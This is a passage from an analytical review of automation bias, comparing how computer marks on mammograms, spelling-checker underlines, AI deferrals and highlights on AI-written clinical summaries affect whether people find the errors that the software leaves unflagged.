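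At that rate, one extra false mark per woman would add about 14 hours to the roughly 330 hours of reading for every 10,000 women. The software would correctly mark four more cancers, or one for about every three and a half extra hours of a radiologist's time. That seems acceptable, but readers may not act on those four marks, and some may be on cancers they would have found anyway.

False recalls are probably the greater harm. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, every radiologist recalled more women when using CAD. The software placed an average of 2.8 marks on each case and marked 82% of the normal cases, so readers had many opportunities to recall a healthy woman.

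Current detectors make far fewer false marks, so a centre has more room to lower the threshold. The threshold chosen can still vary widely. The Nottingham team displayed every area that Lunit's software scored at 10 or more. Other researchers used a threshold of 40 to flag an examination, which gave the same software about the same specificity as an average radiologist.

A centre could instead show less suspicious areas with weaker marks. Some versions of the ImageChecker drew larger marks around areas that the software considered more suspicious. Gilbert and colleagues found that readers were more likely to recall women with larger mass marks, whether or not the women had cancer. The larger marks may have been on more conspicuous areas, so this doesn't prove that readers responded to the size. Du-Crow and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which the colour of an outline showed how likely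 it was to contain a target. Volunteers found more targets with these outlines than with ordinary marks. Neither result shows what happens to cancers that get no mark.

### Training, feedback and local audit

Experts often recommend training. Gommers told RSNA that teaching radiologists to interpret AI critically is key, and Clauser, in an editorial on the Nottingham study, asked for particular care with residents and young radiologists. None of the experiments described here tested whether trained readers miss fewer unmarked cancers than untrained readers.

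In the experiment by Samulski and colleagues, the non-radiologists practised on 60 cases and gained 14 percentage points from the marks, while the radiologists practised on 10 to 30 and gained about four. The two groups differed in many other ways, so practice may not explain the difference. Sossavi's radiologists, who had seen a summary of the AI's common failures, deleted some correct boxes around cancers, so teaching readers to doubt the software could lead them to dismiss some cancers it has marked.

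Readers rarely learn from daily work which types of cancer a particular product fails to mark. Feedback on missed cancers could show them, so it might work better than general warnings, but this too is untested. Six experiments published in 2017 tested another kind of feedback, using eye tracking to show people which parts of an image they had or had not examined. It neither reduced the number of missed targets nor made the search faster.

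A centre could also check which of its own cancers the software had marked. This would produce useful teaching cases, but it could not measure how much the marks affect readers. A centre that screens 10,000 women a year can expect about 80 cancers, of which eight might be unmarked. At the rates in Taplin's experiment, readers would find three of the eight without CAD and between two and three with it. Many centres would have to pool years of data to detect such a difference, and they would still need to know how the same readers perform without marks.

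Planting test cases in routine work, as Evans and colleagues did, would be quicker. A centre could plant mammograms showing cancers that its software fails to mark, and show the software's output to half the readers. This would test experienced readers under ordinary conditions, which few experiments on display design have done.

| Design | Mechanism it targets | Evidence | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
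| Decision recorded before marks appear | Marks draw attention away | Warwick, 2022: fewer misses with a misplaced box, no clear change with no box, more misses of correctly boxed cancers | Volunteers |
| Marks on request | False marks distract readers | Samulski and colleagues and Hupse and colleagues: better average accuracy, no separate result for unmarked cancers | Radiologists, residents and other trained readers |
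| Marks on request | False marks distract readers | Du-Crow and colleagues: no gain in sensitivity | Volunteers |
| Finding revealed after a region is selected | Marks draw attention away, and people demand more evidence for unmarked targets | Drew and colleagues: no detectable loss on unmarked targets | Students |
| Message only on suspicious images | A missing mark counts as evidence | Warwick, 2024: less reliance than with a message on every image | Volunteers |
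| Blunt warning about errors | People trust the marks too much | Warwick, 2023: fewer misses with a misplaced box when cancer was common, but not when it was rare | Volunteers |
| Lower threshold | None directly, but fewer cancers go unmarked | Hologic: four more of 80 cancers marked, twice as many false marks. Schwartz and colleagues: 4.35% more reading time per mark | Software test, and radiologists at work |
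| Training, feedback and audit | Readers relax or give missing marks too much weight | No direct test | None |

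## Errors outside the highlights in text checking

Word processors have underlined possible spelling and grammar errors for decades, and their checkers make the same two kinds of mistake as CAD. They underline some correct text and miss some real errors. In 2005, Dennis Galletta of the University of Pittsburgh and colleagues published an experiment on how both kinds of mistake affect people who edit with the checker on.

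### Spelling and grammar checkers

Sixty-five students edited a business letter in Microsoft Word, 37 with the checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that the checker underlined, five errors that it missed, and five correct passages that it underlined by mistake. One of the missed errors was "role-out" for "roll-out", which the checker accepted because "role" is a real word. The researchers split the students into verbally stronger and weaker halves using admission test scores.

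The checker helped students fix the errors it underlined, and the weaker students caught up with the stronger ones. When it underlined correct passages, both groups did worse than without it because they changed text that was already right. Without the checker, the stronger students found many more of the errors it failed to underline than the weaker students did. With it, they left nearly twice as many of these errors in the letter, and their advantage disappeared.

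The San Mateo Daily Journal reported error totals for the 33 undergraduates in the study. Without the checker, stronger students made an average of 5 errors and weaker students made 12.3. With it, they made 16 and 17. These totals combine all kinds of error, and they are higher than the number of test passages, so they must include other errors, perhaps ones that students introduced. The checker missed only five errors in the letter, so these can account for at most five of the stronger students' eleven extra errors.

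Alberdi and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that this kind of software failure can harm skilled people more than less skilled ones. The best mammogram readers in the UK trial also seemed to lose the most with CAD. In the experiment, this may be partly because the weaker students already missed many of these errors, so their detection rate had less room to fall. But if the stronger students had searched only slightly less carefully, they should have kept some of their advantage. They kept none, so they had probably almost stopped looking for errors in text without underlines.

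The experiment can't show why, because every student who used the checker also saw five false underlines, which may have distracted them from the rest of the letter. A version without false underlines would have separated that distraction from the reassurance of seeing no line. The students were also editing someone else's letter, with little at stake, and five missed errors is a small sample.

Alberdi and colleagues describe research in which people relied on a tool much less once they noticed its errors. But writers, like mammogram readers, may never learn of the errors that both they and the software missed.

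### When the AI withholds its advice

Some AI systems give advice on certain items and withhold it on others. Developers usually estimate the benefit by assuming that people will handle the items without advice as they would if they had no AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients.

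The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't keep up with the body's needs. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or none. Clinicians judged how likely each cause was and decided whether to give the matching treatment (antibiotics, diuretics or steroids). An AI model scored each cause from 0 to 100 and classified it as present if the score was 50 or more.

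Each clinician worked through nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to two groups. One group of 125 saw every AI score. The other group of 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some scores. Before they could continue, these clinicians had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

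The researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide when the model would defer. They withheld 28 of the 135 predictions, and about 90% of those 28 were wrong. This let them study how clinicians respond to nearly ideal deferrals. A real system would have to estimate its own uncertainty, and would let more wrong predictions through.

The table shows treatment decisions on the conditions for which the AI's prediction was withheld, or would have been.

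| | No AI | All predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions significantly lowered accuracy, from 62% to 50%. Withholding them raised it to 55%, which was not significantly different from the result without AI. The improvement came entirely from less overtreatment. Clinicians still left 42% of the real conditions untreated, significantly more than the 31% without AI. Their diagnoses, the study's main planned outcome, followed a similar pattern.

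Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the condition was absent, even though their understanding had been tested. If so, they should also have treated fewer patients without the condition, but this overtreatment rate stayed at about 40%. *d′* fell from 0.75 to 0.43, while the criterion rose only slightly, from −0.12 to 0.01. The clinicians therefore seem to have become worse at telling who had the condition, rather than just more reluctant to treat. This is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the overtreatment rate with deferrals runs from 19% to 68%.

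The researchers' other explanation is that the visible predictions drew attention to other causes. The 28 withheld predictions were spread over 23 patients, so most of these patients had one withheld prediction and two visible ones. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure may think less about pneumonia. This would resemble reading a mammogram whose only marks are away from the cancer.

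Tiredness or haste later in the survey could also have increased undertreatment, because all the cases without AI came first. Undertreatment rose by about the same amount in both AI groups, as would be expected if either were the cause. In the randomised comparison, which was between the two AI groups, withholding wrong predictions clearly reduced overtreatment but made no difference to undertreatment.

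Tiredness does not easily explain why undertreatment rose more among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool. Among these 181 clinicians, it rose from 30% without AI to 43% with deferrals, compared with a rise from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had used one. Experience with such tools may help, but the researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group also included more men, more physicians and older clinicians.

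Deferrals raised undertreatment about as much among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have less training, as among physicians (10 points against 11). When the AI showed its wrong predictions, the nurse practitioners and physician assistants lost more accuracy than the physicians (18 points against 10), although they had been slightly more accurate without AI.

Like a highlight, a deferral draws the clinician's attention to a specific item. It means that the software has no advice on that item and the clinician should judge it independently. If a sentence has no highlight, a reviewer could reasonably assume that the software has checked it and found no problem. Missing highlights may therefore reassure people more than deferrals do, but this experiment cannot show by how much.

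### What clinicians miss without highlights

Clinicians also miss errors in text without highlights, so the effect of highlights has to be measured against what clinicians find unaided. There is little evidence on AI-drafted notes. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians wrote discharge notes with the help of drafts from a large language model. An audit of 50 drafts found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. All but the least experienced physician removed it.

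The audit also found six omissions. When the same physicians wrote notes for those patients without AI, they left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes. The researchers took this to mean that the missing details were not very important. It could also mean that people and software tend to overlook the same things, as readers and CAD do with difficult cancers. The audit does not report how often the physicians added the missing items when they edited the drafts.

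*For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The paper adds that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the clinician has to notice that something is absent.

Counting clinicians' corrections does not reveal the errors they missed. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined notes from 200 real consultations. Clinicians most often changed facts about tests and procedures, symptoms, prescriptions and diagnoses, and seldom changed the style. Finding the errors they missed would require comparing the finished notes with the recordings.

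Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, provide a larger baseline from 95,582 radiology reports at a hospital in Kunming, China. Junior radiologists had drafted the reports and senior radiologists had reviewed them as part of normal work, but 4.6% still contained at least one error visible from the text alone, such as "left" for "right" or a conclusion that contradicted the findings.

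The researchers then gave three other radiologists 300 of the faulty reports, which contained 335 errors and no highlights. The radiologists spent about a minute on each report, and each found and correctly classified between 45% and 67% of the errors. They noticed more errors than this, because an error put in the wrong category counted as a miss. But they knew they were looking for errors, and every report had at least one. In ordinary work, fewer than one report in twenty had an error, which could make the errors easier to miss.

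A language model found and correctly classified 96% of the errors in the same reports, which gives hospitals a reason to want such a model to highlight errors for their staff. Wang and colleagues compared the model with the radiologists but did not test radiologists who could see the model's findings, so their study does not show how highlights would affect whether radiologists find the errors the model missed.

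### Highlighted summaries

Highlights on machine-written text can mark supporting facts instead of doubtful passages. In *HoT* (2025), a language model highlighted the facts in its answer that came from the question, so a missing highlight did not suggest that a statement was safe. In the study, 63 students decided whether answers to arithmetic and reading problems were correct, and *HoT* reports that the highlights helped them decide faster. It also cites earlier work on classification tasks in which good highlights saved people time and poor ones made them less accurate.

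Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested highlights that do signal likely errors. Their software highlights sentences in a patient summary in red if the medical record may not support them, and sentences in the record in blue if they seem important but are missing from the summary.

To decide which summary sentences to highlight in red, a language model rates each one five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0). The software highlights the sentence if its average rating is at or below a threshold, *λ*. The researchers set *λ* using *n* documents in which they had already labelled the unsupported sentences. Let *R*(*λ*) be the share of those documents in which at least one unsupported sentence would have no highlight. They chose the lowest threshold that satisfied this condition:

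*n* / (*n* + 1) × *R*(*λ*) + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

Here *α* is the risk they were willing to accept, usually 15%. With 350 documents, the condition allows up to 51 to contain an unhighlighted error. If future documents resemble these, the expected share with such an error is at most 15%.

In tests on summaries of hospital stays, 12.5% of the summaries had at least one unsupported sentence that the software didn't highlight. The software highlighted two or three of the roughly 17 sentences in a typical summary, and it caught 86% of all unsupported sentences. By these figures, about one in a hundred unhighlighted sentences was unsupported, compared with about four in ten highlighted ones.

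Three clinicians then reviewed 25 documents each. The researchers randomly chose which documents would have highlights, giving 37 reviews with them and 38 without. In each review, the clinician read the source record and the summary, selected important source sentences that the summary omitted, and edited the summary.

The table compares how they handled the two kinds of error. Bedi and colleagues published the percentages for unsupported sentences, but the two figures for omissions with highlights are estimates from their published averages.

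| | No highlights shown, all errors | Highlights shown, highlighted errors | Highlights shown, unhighlighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported sentences that clinicians changed | 47% | 51% | 58% |
| Omissions that clinicians selected | 50% | about 67% | about 52% |

Unlike mammogram readers, who did worse on unmarked cancers, the clinicians showed no sign of doing worse on unhighlighted errors. They changed a slightly larger share of the unsupported sentences without a highlight than of those with one. They selected about the same share of the unhighlighted omissions as they did of all omissions when they had no highlights.

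But the first column is not a proper baseline for the last one, because it covers every error, including those that the software would have highlighted. If the unhighlighted errors were easier to spot than the others, clinicians might have found even more of them without highlights, and the table would not show this loss. If they were harder to spot, as unmarked cancers usually are, the highlights may even have helped clinicians find them.

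The figures for unsupported sentences have other problems. A clinician can change a sentence without noticing that it is wrong, and one of the three clinicians said they rewrote most summaries from scratch. At the error rates reported for these kinds of documents, the 37 reviews with highlights would have contained only about 40 unsupported sentences. The clinicians changed 51% of the highlighted ones, 58% of the unhighlighted ones and 56% overall. The overall rate is closer to the unhighlighted rate, so if these are simple percentages of all the sentences, fewer than half of the unsupported sentences had a highlight. The study used an earlier version of the software, which may have caught far fewer errors than the version described above.

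The three clinicians, who all co-wrote the paper, also had little opportunity to rely on the highlights because they had to search the whole record for missing information. They spent 11.3 minutes on each review with highlights and 11.4 minutes without. A clinician with only a minute to approve a summary might rely on the highlights much more.

### Missing information

Omissions create a problem that CAD does not have. A visible cancer can be seen on the mammogram even if the software doesn't mark it, but when a summary leaves out an allergy, there is no sentence to highlight, and a reviewer who reads only the summary can't find the omission. Bedi and colleagues put the blue highlights on the source record for this reason, but they help only clinicians who open it.

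Some automatic checkers are also designed to check what a note contains. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reproduces instructions for a language model that checks AI-written notes against a transcript of the consultation. The central instruction is to examine each thing in the note that is worded differently from the transcript, so it does not cover a symptom that the note omits.

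The main result in *CARE* is that 79.0% of omissions came to the clinicians' attention with highlights, compared with 50.4% without them. But this counts every omission the software highlighted, even if the clinician did nothing about it. The share that clinicians selected themselves rose only to 60.3%, which was not a statistically significant increase (P = 0.08). In a later language-model check of 70 of the edited summaries, editing had reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points with or without highlights.

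Much of the 50.4% may reflect how many sentences the clinicians selected. They selected about 33 source sentences in each review, and the reported reading times imply that a typical record had a little over 80. Someone who picked 33 of them at random would find about 40% of the omissions. If so, any effect of highlights on the clinicians' search would be hard to see. The clinicians also varied greatly. Without highlights, one found 20% of the omissions and another found 70%.

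Other evaluations of software that detects omissions cover only the omissions it finds. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed the ten most likely omissions that the software had listed for each of 25 AI-written hospital summaries. At least one clinician considered 141 of the 250 to be clinically meaningful, and both considered 71 to be. The corresponding figures for a rival method were 83 and 17. This is good evidence that the software's list is useful, but the clinicians did not search for omissions outside the list.

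None of these studies compared how often clinicians find the same errors in a summary when only other sentences are highlighted and when nothing is. Bedi and colleagues came closest, because they reported what clinicians did with unhighlighted errors. To complete the comparison, they would need to run the software on the documents that clinicians reviewed without highlights, identify the errors it missed, and count how many of those the clinicians had found.

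## What the findings predict for clinicians who check only highlighted statements

The text-checking experiments do not settle whether highlighting some statements in a patient summary makes clinicians worse at finding errors in the others. The mammography studies suggest an answer, if checking a summary is similar enough to reading a mammogram. The table shows which parts of the two tasks correspond.

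| Reading a mammogram | Checking a machine-written summary |
|---|---|
| Mark on an area of the image | Highlight on a statement |
| False mark | Highlight on a correct statement |
| Unmarked cancer | Unhighlighted error |
| Share of cancers marked | Share of errors highlighted |
| Recalling a woman with cancer | Correcting an error |
| Recalling a healthy woman | Changing a statement that was right |

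The comparison between reading mammograms and checking highlighted statements is weakest for recall and correction. A healthy woman who is recalled has further tests, which usually show that nothing is wrong, but a clinician who changes a correct statement adds an error to the summary, and no further test follows.

The argument for highlighting is that errors are sparse, so someone who checks every sentence spends most of the time on correct text. *Reverse Probing* (2026), which describes software for finding doubtful passages in clinical summaries, notes that most sentences are supported and that unsupported content appears in short, scattered stretches.

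### Guided reading and highlights-only review

Clinicians can read the whole summary and pay extra attention to the highlighted statements (guided reading), or they can check only the highlighted statements and accept the rest unread (highlights-only review).

The mammography experiments tested guided reading. Alberdi and colleagues, for example, told readers to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the marks. The losses occurred even though readers were supposed to look at everything.

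The main weakness of checking only highlighted statements is clear without an experiment. An error in an unhighlighted statement will stay in the summary unless it is noticed by chance, however skilled the clinician is.

Some researchers already describe this kind of review as a benefit. Bedi and colleagues give the example of a 33-sentence summary of a conversation between a doctor and a man with heart failure. Their software highlighted six sentences of the summary and six of the conversation's 38 turns, and they point out that a clinician could read those instead of the full encounter. The highlights covered both unsupported sentences and both omissions, so the clinician would have missed nothing. But in their tests, about 12% of summaries of this kind contained at least one unsupported sentence with no highlight, and a clinician who reads only highlights can't tell which summaries those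 are.

*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* calls a full review ideal, but suggests that clinicians concentrate on the kinds of content that AI-written notes most often leave out, such as patients' social circumstances and normal findings.

Clinicians who start with guided reading may also end up checking only the highlights without deciding to, for example if they assume the software has checked any text it didn't highlight.

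### An example with 2,000 errors

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a batch of summaries contains 2,000 errors, and clinicians who read everything without highlights find half of them. With highlights, clinicians find 85% of the highlighted errors. Those doing guided reading also find 30% of the unhighlighted errors, down from 50%, and those who read only the highlights find none.

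| Share of errors highlighted | Type of review | Highlighted errors left | Unhighlighted errors left | All errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Full reading, highlights hidden | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 80% | Guided reading | 240 | 280 | 520 |
| 80% | Highlights only | 240 | 400 | 640 |
| 50% | Full reading, highlights hidden | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 50% | Guided reading | 150 | 700 | 850 |
| 50% | Highlights only | 150 | 1,000 | 1,150 |

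If the software highlights 80% of the errors, both kinds of review leave far fewer errors than a full reading without highlights. If it highlights only half, guided reading still helps, but highlights-only review leaves 150 more errors than a full reading without them.

The break-even formula used earlier for cancers also applies here. Highlights raise detection of highlighted errors by 35 percentage points, from 50% to 85%. Guided reading lowers detection of unhighlighted errors by 20 points, so it breaks even when the software highlights 20 / (35 + 20) of the errors, or about 36%. Highlights-only review lowers it by 50 points, to zero, so it breaks even at 50 / (35 + 50), or about 59%.

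These thresholds depend heavily on how many errors clinicians find without highlights. The radiologists in Kunming who searched faulty reports found and correctly classified between 45% and 67% of the errors. If clinicians find 67% without highlights, checking only highlighted statements would match that rate only if the software highlighted 79% of the errors.

Clinicians could also do much worse than the invented 50%. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a software company's study in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI-written notes and unaided clinicians found them in 6.2%. If all the automated reviewer's findings were real errors, clinicians may have noticed only about a quarter of the faulty notes. If the unaided rate is 25%, highlights-only review would break even at 29%. But the automated reviewer may have counted things a clinician would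 reasonably let pass.

One set of real figures falls close to the 59% threshold. In *SpanUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) scored statements written by a language model by having the model answer the same question 20 more times. A statement's score was the share of new answers that contradicted it, ignoring answers that didn't mention the point. People then checked 2,000 of the statements against outside sources and found about 370 wrong.

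Highlighting every statement with a score of at least 0.5 would have marked 291 statements, including about 226 errors, or 61% of all the errors. At the invented 85% detection rate, someone who read only the highlighted statements would find just over half of all the errors. That is the same share as in the invented full reading, but the person would read only about a seventh of the text. The statements were answers to general questions, though, so the figures may not apply to patient summaries.

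### When unhighlighted errors do more harm

A simple count of errors gives a misspelt name the same weight as a missing allergy. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 invented errors could seriously harm a patient, and that the software highlights 80% of all errors but only 40% of these 200. A full reading without highlights would leave 100 of the harmful errors, guided reading would leave 96, and highlights-only review would leave 132. Compared with a full reading without highlights, highlights-only review would therefore leave over a third fewer errors in total but about a third more harmful ones.

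Suppose an average unhighlighted error does *k* times as much harm as an average highlighted one. If the software highlights 80% of the errors, highlights-only review does more harm than a full reading without highlights once *k* exceeds 2.8, and guided reading does more harm once *k* exceeds 7. If the software highlights half of the errors, guided reading does more harm once *k* exceeds 1.75, and highlights-only review does more harm even when the two kinds of error are equally harmful.

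Whether software tends to miss the harmful errors depends on how it detects errors. Software that flags a language model's inconsistent statements will miss errors that the model makes every time. In the human check by Zhang and colleagues, about a quarter of the wrong statements had scores below 0.2, meaning the model had repeated them fairly consistently.

Such errors may also sound convincing to a clinician. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) found that when language models kept an uncertain finding in a rewritten clinical text, they stated it as definite about two times in five. A reviewer who sees "pneumonia" instead of "possible pneumonia" has no hint that the finding was uncertain.

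*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a summary that called a patient's narrowed heart valve "severe" when the record said "moderate", which could lead a physician towards the wrong treatment. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* lists a pelvic scan wrongly reported as normal and an examination for patients with dizziness reported as positive when it was negative. Software that compares each statement with the record has a good chance of catching these contradictions, so some harmful errors are likely to be highlighted.

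Missing allergy and medication information is a stronger reason for concern, because such omissions are dangerous and difficult for software to detect. Fox and colleagues found that missing or wrongly recorded allergy and medication information made up the largest group of failures in the AI-written notes they audited.

### Predictions that a study could test

If the mammography findings apply to text, clinicians will find fewer errors in unhighlighted statements when other statements are highlighted than when none are. A fair test would use the same errors in both conditions. To detect a fall in the share of errors found from 50% to 30%, researchers would need roughly 90 readings of unhighlighted errors in each condition, and more if only a few clinicians did all the reading. If the software highlights 80% of errors, they would need about 450 errors per condition, so they would probably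 have to plant some.

Alberdi's team found that readers with computer marks recalled 13 percentage points fewer cancers than readers without them when the marks were only elsewhere on the mammogram, and 25 points fewer when there were no marks at all. For clinicians who check only highlighted statements, the loss may be closer to 13 points. A typical hospital summary in the tests by Bedi and colleagues had two or three highlights, so a summary with an unhighlighted error will usually have highlights elsewhere.

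Checking only highlighted statements should reduce the share of errors found more for careful reviewers than for careless ones, because two clinicians who check the same highlighted statements equally well will find the same errors, however thorough they used to be. The three clinicians in Bedi's study found 70%, 63% and 20% of omissions without highlights. If each found 85% of the highlighted omissions and no others, the software would have to highlight 82%, 74% and 24% of omissions, respectively, for them to find as many as before.

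The evidence on guided reading is mixed. In the spelling-checker experiment, the stronger students lost their whole advantage on errors that the checker did not underline. In Bedi's study, the clinician who did best without highlights gained the least from them, finding 71% of omissions with highlights, while the other two each improved by 13 points. None of the three did worse with highlights, but three people are far too few to establish a pattern.

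Results from explicit AI advice point partly the other way. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, undertreatment rose by about the same amount among physicians and clinicians with less training. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that experience reduced but did not eliminate the influence of wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment. But training and experience aren't the same as careful reading. A direct test would first measure each reviewer's unaided detection rate, then compare losses on a different set of errors, so that luck in the first session doesn't make a reviewer look careful.

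Clinicians should also miss more unhighlighted errors as they come to trust the highlights. Researchers could test this by planting such errors in reviewers' first week with the software and again some months later, and comparing the results with those of a group that never sees highlights. The closest existing result counts against this prediction, because undertreatment in Jabbour's study rose mainly among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool. But the others had used different tools, and that experience may have made them sceptical.

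Trust in the highlights would matter most if the software became less accurate without anyone noticing. In one test, Bedi and colleagues set the highlighting threshold using short hospital records and applied it to long ones. An unhighlighted error appeared in 17.5% of summaries, compared with 12.7% when they set the threshold using records of mixed length. A clinician who moved to a ward with longer records would see the same kind of highlights and have no obvious reason to read more carefully.

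Finally, clinicians should catch more errors on average even while they miss more of the unhighlighted ones. In the invented example with 80% highlighted, guided reading reduces the errors left in the summaries from 1,000 to 520, but raises the number of unhighlighted ones from 200 to 280. A hospital that counted only the total would consider the software a success, perhaps rightly, but would not know that its clinicians had become worse at reading unhighlighted text.

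A study could also prove these predictions wrong. If clinicians found the same share of unhighlighted errors with and without highlights, even after months of use, then guided reading would not make them miss more errors. Reviewing only the highlighted statements still would, because clinicians would not check the rest.

### How checking text differs from reading mammograms

A clinician who doubts a statement can check it against the patient's record instead of relying on the lack of a highlight, whereas a mammogram reader who is unsure must wait for further tests. This should make losses smaller in guided reading, but only when clinicians open the record. Even then, some may trust the software over the record, as many students in the flight-monitoring experiment trusted the aid over their instruments. *Augmentation or erosion?* also raises the concern that fluent, confident language could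 make people more likely to accept a machine's errors, though it found no study that had tested this.

The record can be wrong too. Fox and colleagues found that two of three commercial products had written up physical examinations for consultations held by telephone. The clinician who made the call should know that no examination happened, but a colleague who reads the note later may not. If that note becomes part of the record, software that checks a new summary against it will leave the examination unhighlighted because the note supports it.

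Omissions are a strong reason not to rely on reviewing only highlighted statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested eight versions of an automatic checker on pairs of notes in which one note had a planted error. The checkers picked out the faulty note 79–94% of the time when it contained added or altered content, but only 50–63% of the time when a fact was missing, compared with 50% for guessing.

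The same researchers did better by having the software list the facts in the consultation and then look for each one in the note. One version flagged 25% of the notes with a missing fact, and another flagged 37% but raised more false alarms. Even 37% is barely above the invented break-even point for guided reading and far below the 59% needed for highlights-only review. People may have less trouble with omissions than software does. The paper cites a study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other planted factual errors.

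Highlighting the source record helps, but it can use up the time that highlights were meant to save. To catch about nine in ten omissions from long documents, Bedi's software had to highlight 62–72% of the source sentences. At least one omission still went unhighlighted in 56–94% of those documents. Omissions are common. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave written feedback on 147 summaries and reported missing information more often than invented information.

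Errors in AI-written text are also far more common than cancers in screening. Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through the three products and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes, whereas fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer. The failure rate depends on what counts as a failure, and on a sample of the notes it ranged from 28% to 97% under different standards.

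People miss more targets when targets are rare, so a higher error rate should make clinicians more alert and give them more chances to see what the software misses. But this advantage may largely disappear in the unhighlighted text. Only about one in a hundred unhighlighted sentences in Bedi's hospital summaries was unsupported, so errors there were about as rare as cancers in screening. Because each summary has many sentences, one in eight summaries contained an unhighlighted error. At the ImageChecker's middle threshold, fewer than one woman in a thousand would have an unmarked cancer. Accepting everything the software doesn't flag is therefore much riskier for a summary than for a mammogram, unless most of the errors are trivial.

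Interval cancers eventually reveal some of the cancers that readers missed, but patient summaries have no counterpart. A wrong statement in a summary may never be discovered, and it can spread. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) added AI-written notes containing unsupported possible diagnoses to hospital records and had language models summarise them. The unsupported diagnoses passed into the summaries, and the usual automatic quality measures did not detect the problem. Because the notes were written for the experiment, the results don't show how often this happens in hospitals.

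With so little feedback, clinicians are unlikely to learn which errors the highlights miss, and they will probably overlook more of those errors as they come to trust the highlights. Unlike screening programmes, which must wait years for cancers to appear, hospitals can take a random sample of approved summaries and check every sentence against the record straight away.

The best argument for checking only highlighted statements is that it saves time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies to patients than they would writing their own. If clinicians have to check every summary in full, the software may save no time.

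Suppose the 2,000 errors in the invented example are spread over 10,000 summaries, and that guided reading takes a minute per summary while highlights-only review takes 15 seconds. Reading only the highlights would save 125 hours. With 80% of errors highlighted, it would also leave 120 more errors in place than guided reading, about one for each hour saved. With 50% highlighted, it would leave 300 more, between two and three for each hour saved. Many clinicians might accept one extra minor error in return for an hour with patients, but few would accept an error as serious as a missing allergy.

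Highlights-only review should also be compared with what clinicians would otherwise do in the time they have. A clinician with 15 seconds for a summary will not read all of it carefully, even if hospital policy requires it. If they would otherwise skim it and find a quarter of the errors, checking the highlighted statements properly could be a better use of that time.

### Which display remedies could carry over

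Lowering the threshold for highlighting is the remedy most likely to suit text. A false mark on a mammogram can lead to an unnecessary recall or even a biopsy, whereas a clinician can usually dismiss a false highlight by checking one sentence against the record. Bedi and colleagues suggest accepting less risk of missed errors where they would be harmful, as in plans for the medicines a patient takes home. But every extra highlight takes time to check, and if the software highlights most of the text, checking only the highlights becomes a full reading.

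A hospital could also require clinicians to read certain statements even if they aren't highlighted. In the invented example with 200 harmful errors, highlights-only review left 132. Suppose all 200 were in statements about allergies and medicines, and clinicians read every such statement. If they found half of the unhighlighted errors, 72 harmful errors would remain, and if they found 30%, 96 would. Both results are better than the 100 left by a full reading without highlights. This wouldn't help with an allergy that the summary omits. To help clinicians catch such omissions, the software would have to list the allergies and medicines in the record beside the summary for comparison.

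Having clinicians edit the summary before the highlights appear would work only with guided reading, since clinicians who check only highlights would have nothing to do in the first step. Delayed boxes helped mainly on images with a misplaced box. This is encouraging for text, because a summary with an unhighlighted error will usually have highlights on other statements. But delaying the boxes also made volunteers miss more of the correctly boxed cancers, and clinicians may likewise be reluctant to change a sentence they have just approved.

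Highlights that appear only when a clinician selects a statement, like mammography marks shown on request, wouldn't distract from the rest of the summary, but they can't help with an error the clinician never suspected. Clinicians also couldn't check only the highlighted statements, because no highlight would appear until they selected a statement.

Software designers should be wary of putting green ticks or labels such as "verified" on unhighlighted statements, because volunteers relied more on an explicit message that no cancer was present than on the lack of a message. A "not checked" label would be more accurate for statements the software has skipped, although clinicians in Jabbour's study still undertreated patients when the AI openly declined to give advice.

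Planting errors to test reviewers would be easier with summaries than with mammograms. A hospital could change a dose or delete an allergy in a copy of a real summary, leave the change unhighlighted, and see whether the reviewer noticed before the correct version went into the record. Reviewers who read only the highlights would miss nearly all of these errors, so the results would also show how many reviewers had stopped reading the rest.
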